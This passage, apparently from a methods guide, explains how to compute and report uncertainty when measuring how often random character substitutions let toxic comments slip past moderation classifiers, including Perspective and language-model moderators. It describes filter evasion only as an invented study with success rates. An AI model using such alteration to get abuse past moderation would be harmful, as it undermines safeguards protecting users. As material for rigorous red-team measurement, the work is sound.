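The difference is 26/200, or 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.56 points, so the 95% interval is about 6 to 20 points. This interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The separate intervals overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero, for two reasons. First, requiring no overlap is too strict a test even for unrelated samples, because one rate is unlikely to be at the top of its interval while the other is at the bottom. If the two rates had come from different comments, the interval for the difference would be 3.4 to 22.6 points, which also excludes zero. Second, using the same comments narrows that interval further, because each comment's two outcomes are correlated (0.47).

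Miller recommends reporting that correlation along with the difference and its standard error. Readers cannot calculate the paired interval from the two separate intervals alone.

The same formulas apply to the main comparison. Suppose the attack succeeds on 52 comments only at 20% and on ten only at 10%. The difference in success rates is 21 percentage points, with an interval of about 14 to 28.

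These formulas are reliable only when a reasonable number of comments change outcome. In a pilot of 20 comments, the attack might succeed on four only at the higher rate and on one only at the lower. McNemar's formula gives 1.8, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.18. An exact test, which treats the five comments as coin tosses, gives 0.375. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples the usual paired intervals also contain the true value less often than they should, and they recommend a Bayesian version that takes the pairing into account.

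### Fitting the success curve

Pairwise comparisons use only two alteration rates at a time. A logistic model summarises all four with a slope. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. For comment i at alteration rate x, the model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = αᵢ + β log₂(x)

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds on that comment. Each comment has its own baseline, αᵢ, which is higher for comments that are easier to disguise. The slope, β, is the same for all of them. Because the model uses the base-2 logarithm of x, each doubling of the alteration rate multiplies the odds of success by e^β. A slope of 1.1, for example, triples the odds, which would raise a comment with a 20% chance of success to 43%.

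The logarithm of the percentage of characters altered suits these results because the log-odds of the overall success rate rise by similar amounts (0.93, 0.88 and 0.54) over the three doublings of that percentage. A straight line against the percentage itself would fit badly, because the rise per percentage point shrinks from 0.19 to 0.03.

Estimating 200 baselines separately from four results each would exaggerate the slope. A mixed model instead assumes that the baselines follow a bell curve and estimates its centre and width. Another method, conditional logistic regression, removes the baselines by using only comments whose outcome changes. With two alteration rates, it estimates that the odds multiply by b/c, which for the step from 20% to 40% is 40/14, or 2.9.

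In the overall success rates, the same step raises the odds from 104/96 to 130/70, which multiplies them by only 1.7. Both figures are correct, because 2.9 applies to a typical comment and 1.7 to the collection as a whole. The pooled curve is flatter because it averages over comments on which attacks start to succeed at different points.

As an extreme case, suppose each comment had a threshold alteration rate, below which the classifier always caught it and above which it always missed it. Each comment's curve would be a vertical step, but if the thresholds were spread out, the pooled curve would still rise smoothly. A pooled success rate of 52% at an alteration rate of 20% therefore does not mean that each comment has a 52% chance of getting through.

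Extending a fitted curve beyond the tested rates is also risky. A pooled logistic model fits the four results well, with predictions of 17%, 30%, 49% and 67%. At an alteration rate of 100%, it predicts a success rate of 85%. But the program replaces characters with random letters, so at that rate nothing remains of the original comment. The true success rate is about zero because raters can't find an insult in the altered text.

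### Testing for a plateau

To find out whether the curve levels off, the operator can add a term to the model that lets the slope change after 20%. A negative estimate would mean that the last doubling has less effect than the earlier ones. Because a curve can slow down without becoming flat, the operator also has to check the difference between the results at 20% and 40%. Here it is at least 6 points, which rules out a plateau between those rates. The curve might still level off after 40%, and testing that would require at least one higher rate.

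A non-significant difference would not prove a plateau. If the last step had been 2 points with an interval of −5 to 9, the data would be compatible with both a flat curve and a substantial rise. To claim a plateau, the operator should first choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as 5 points either way, and then check that the whole interval falls within those limits. This is an equivalence test, which by convention uses a 90% interval.

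Two hundred comments are too few to confirm that the curve is flat. If 20% of them change outcome, the 90% interval extends 5.2 points on each side of the estimate, so even a measured difference of zero would fail the test. An 80% chance of confirming a truly flat curve would require nearly 700 comments.

### Resampling whole texts

Some quantities, such as the slope of a mixed model or a difference in F1 scores, have no simple formula for their uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates it by drawing 200 comments at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculating the quantity. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

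Whenever the program draws a comment, it must take all of that comment's results together, as Wang and colleagues did with the source items in their Chinese benchmark. Drawing from the 800 results separately would break the link between versions of the same comment. The error this causes can go in either direction:

- For the average success rate over all four alteration rates, it would give a margin of error of 3.4 points. If the correlation between results for the same comment is 0.4, the correct margin is about 4.6.
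- For the difference between 20% and 40%, it would give a margin of 9.6 points instead of 7.0.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and uses a formula for clustered standard errors instead. The formula multiplies the deviations from the mean for each pair of results in a cluster and adds up the products, so the standard error grows when results in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test, so testers can't assume the same correction for every test.

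In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals and clustered normal intervals both had too little coverage when there were few items. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate had the right coverage throughout. The relevant sample size is the number of clusters. In the earlier example of 200 comments with only ten distinct insults, resampling comments would be misleading if results depended mainly on the insult, and resampling ten insults would be unreliable. Qiu cites a 2008 article by Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller on refining the bootstrap for clustered data.

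### Random seeds and repeated verdicts

The program that alters the comments uses a random seed, a number that determines which characters it changes. A different seed would alter the same 200 comments differently and produce a somewhat different success rate. Suppose that, at the 20% alteration rate, differences between comments account for 60% of the variance in outcomes and the random choice of alterations accounts for the rest. The success rates of two runs with different seeds would then differ by 3 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

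The Wilson interval accounts for the randomness in the character changes, provided the program draws them independently for each comment. It would be too narrow if one seed determined a single substitution table for all comments, so that every "o" became the same letter. A table that happened to work well would then raise all the results together. The operator would have to repeat the study with several tables to see how much the choice of table affects the results.

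Reporting only the best of several runs is also misleading. With the figures above, the highest of five runs would overstate the success rate by about 2.6 points on average.

A language model used as a moderator adds another source of variation if its verdict on the same text changes between requests. The operator can submit each text several times and average the verdicts before computing the standard error across comments. Miller calculates the benefit when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the model provides the probability of each possible verdict, the operator can use those probabilities directly and avoid this variation.

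The operator should test the moderator at the temperature the site uses. Temperature is the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and lowering it can make the verdicts more stable. Miller advises against lowering it for this purpose, because that changes what the test measures. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

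### Errors by raters

The intervals so far assume that the raters' majority judgment is always right. Suppose that at the 40% alteration rate the classifier missed 150 comments, and raters judged 130 of them still toxic. Some of the 130 may be unreadable, and some of the other 20 may still be clear insults.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for a similar problem, estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) cites their work in connection with language models that grade other models' answers. The corrected share is

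(observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of truly toxic texts that the raters call toxic, and specificity is the share of non-toxic texts that they call non-toxic. To estimate both, the operator needs a set of altered texts with more reliable labels, perhaps from a larger panel of careful readers.

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the corrected share of the 150 missed comments is 0.667/0.75, or 89%. That is about 133 comments, which raises the success rate from 65% to 67%. With a specificity of 60%, the corrected success rate would be 64%.

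The correction is also uncertain. If the specificity of 80% came from 25 non-toxic texts, its 95% interval would run from 61% to 91%, and the corrected success rate could range from about 64% to 68% before allowing for chance in the choice of comments. A bootstrap can include both kinds of uncertainty by resampling the reference texts along with the 200 comments. The operator should check the raters' accuracy separately for each rate of alteration, as for each kind.

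### Many comparisons

Four alteration rates give six pairwise comparisons, and a study with several kinds of alteration or types of abuse can easily involve dozens. If 20 independent comparisons involve no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level.

The main comparison needs no correction if the operator named it in advance. If the operator tests all six pairs, dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them lowers the cutoff for each to 0.83%. The increase from 20% to 40% has a p-value of 0.04%, well below this cutoff. With the same correction, its interval widens from 6–20 points to about 4–22 points.

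Holm's method gives the same protection against false findings and misses fewer real ones. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/6, the next with 5%/5, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

The same issue affects a plotted curve. Each of its four intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, but the chance that all four do is lower. To make that chance at least 95%, the operator can use 98.75% intervals, which would widen the interval at the 20% alteration rate from 6.9 to 8.7 points on each side. The operator should state which kind of interval the plot shows.

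Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if they include every comparison the operator made. Someone who examines 15 types of comment and reports the most striking one has made 15 comparisons. Such a search can suggest ideas for the next study, but the operator should report it as exploratory.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval allows only for chance variation, which, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, is not enough to make two success rates comparable.

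Unrepresentative texts are a common problem. Suppose the operator tests only comments that users reported, but 40% of the site's toxic comments go unreported. If alteration at 20% succeeds on 52% of reported comments and 40% of unreported ones, the rate for the whole site is 47%. A study of 20,000 reported comments would estimate 52% with a margin of error of only 0.7 points, a range far from the site's true rate.

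Results can also change if the service is updated during or after the study. Pozzobon and colleagues found that updates to Perspective affected even recent results. One method for making language models less toxic had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% when its creators published it. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement that explained the change. On a leaderboard about six months old, one model rose from 35th to 23rd when they rescored its old output.

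If a service changes during testing, the change can look like an effect of altering the text. An operator who scored all the 5% versions in March and all the 40% versions in April could not separate the two effects. The operator should score each original and its altered versions in the same session, in random order. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that leaderboards keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. An operator can also score a control set at the start and end of a study. If the classifier normally gives the same text the same score, any change in the control scores suggests that the model has changed.

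### Perspective's closure and replication

Perspective is still running, although Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes it in the past tense. Jigsaw will close it on December 31, 2026 and will not help users move to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026, so teams that did not have access by then already cannot run a replication.

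From 2027, researchers will still be able to recalculate results from old Perspective scores, but they won't be able to score newly altered comments. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. The archive contains only record identifiers and scores, so users must get the texts from the original datasets, some of which may no longer be available. The archive can help researchers check how Perspective rated an unaltered comment, but it can't supply a missing point on a success curve.

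Jigsaw says it publicly shared training data and benchmarks, so researchers can train and test similar classifiers. This would show whether a finding holds for this type of model, but it would not reproduce the behaviour of the Perspective version tested in an earlier study.

Anyone who has access to Perspective and plans to publish results from it should therefore finish scoring before the end of the year and save the score of every original and altered text. For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that researchers can download and keep in a fixed version. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, because users request the "latest" model by a name that doesn't change when the model does.

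### A reporting checklist

Many conferences now ask authors about uncertainty. The checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks them to state what variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. It also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. A report on altered characters should include:

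- the classifier's name and version, the dates of scoring, the threshold, and any prompt or temperature setting
- the source of the texts, how the tester sampled them, and how many the classifier detected before alteration
- the kind of alteration, its extent and unit, and whether a program chose the changes at random or by search, with the number of tries
- the definition of success, the raters' instructions and agreement, and the number of texts they rejected at each alteration rate
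- the number of successes and of separate source texts behind every percentage
- the interval method, and how it handles several versions of the same text
- paired differences for comparisons on the same texts, with the number of texts that changed outcome in each direction
- the comparison named in advance, and the number of others the tester made
- false alarms on harmless texts altered in the same way
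- the random seeds, and a file with the score of every version of every text

The main result of the invented study could then read:

> Replacing 20% of characters with random letters succeeded on 104 of the 200 toxic comments that the classifier originally detected (52%, 95% Wilson interval 45% to 59%). This success rate was 21 percentage points higher than the rate from replacing 10% of characters in the same comments (95% paired interval 14 to 28 points). The test, run on March 3, 2026, used version 2.1 of the classifier with a threshold of 0.8.
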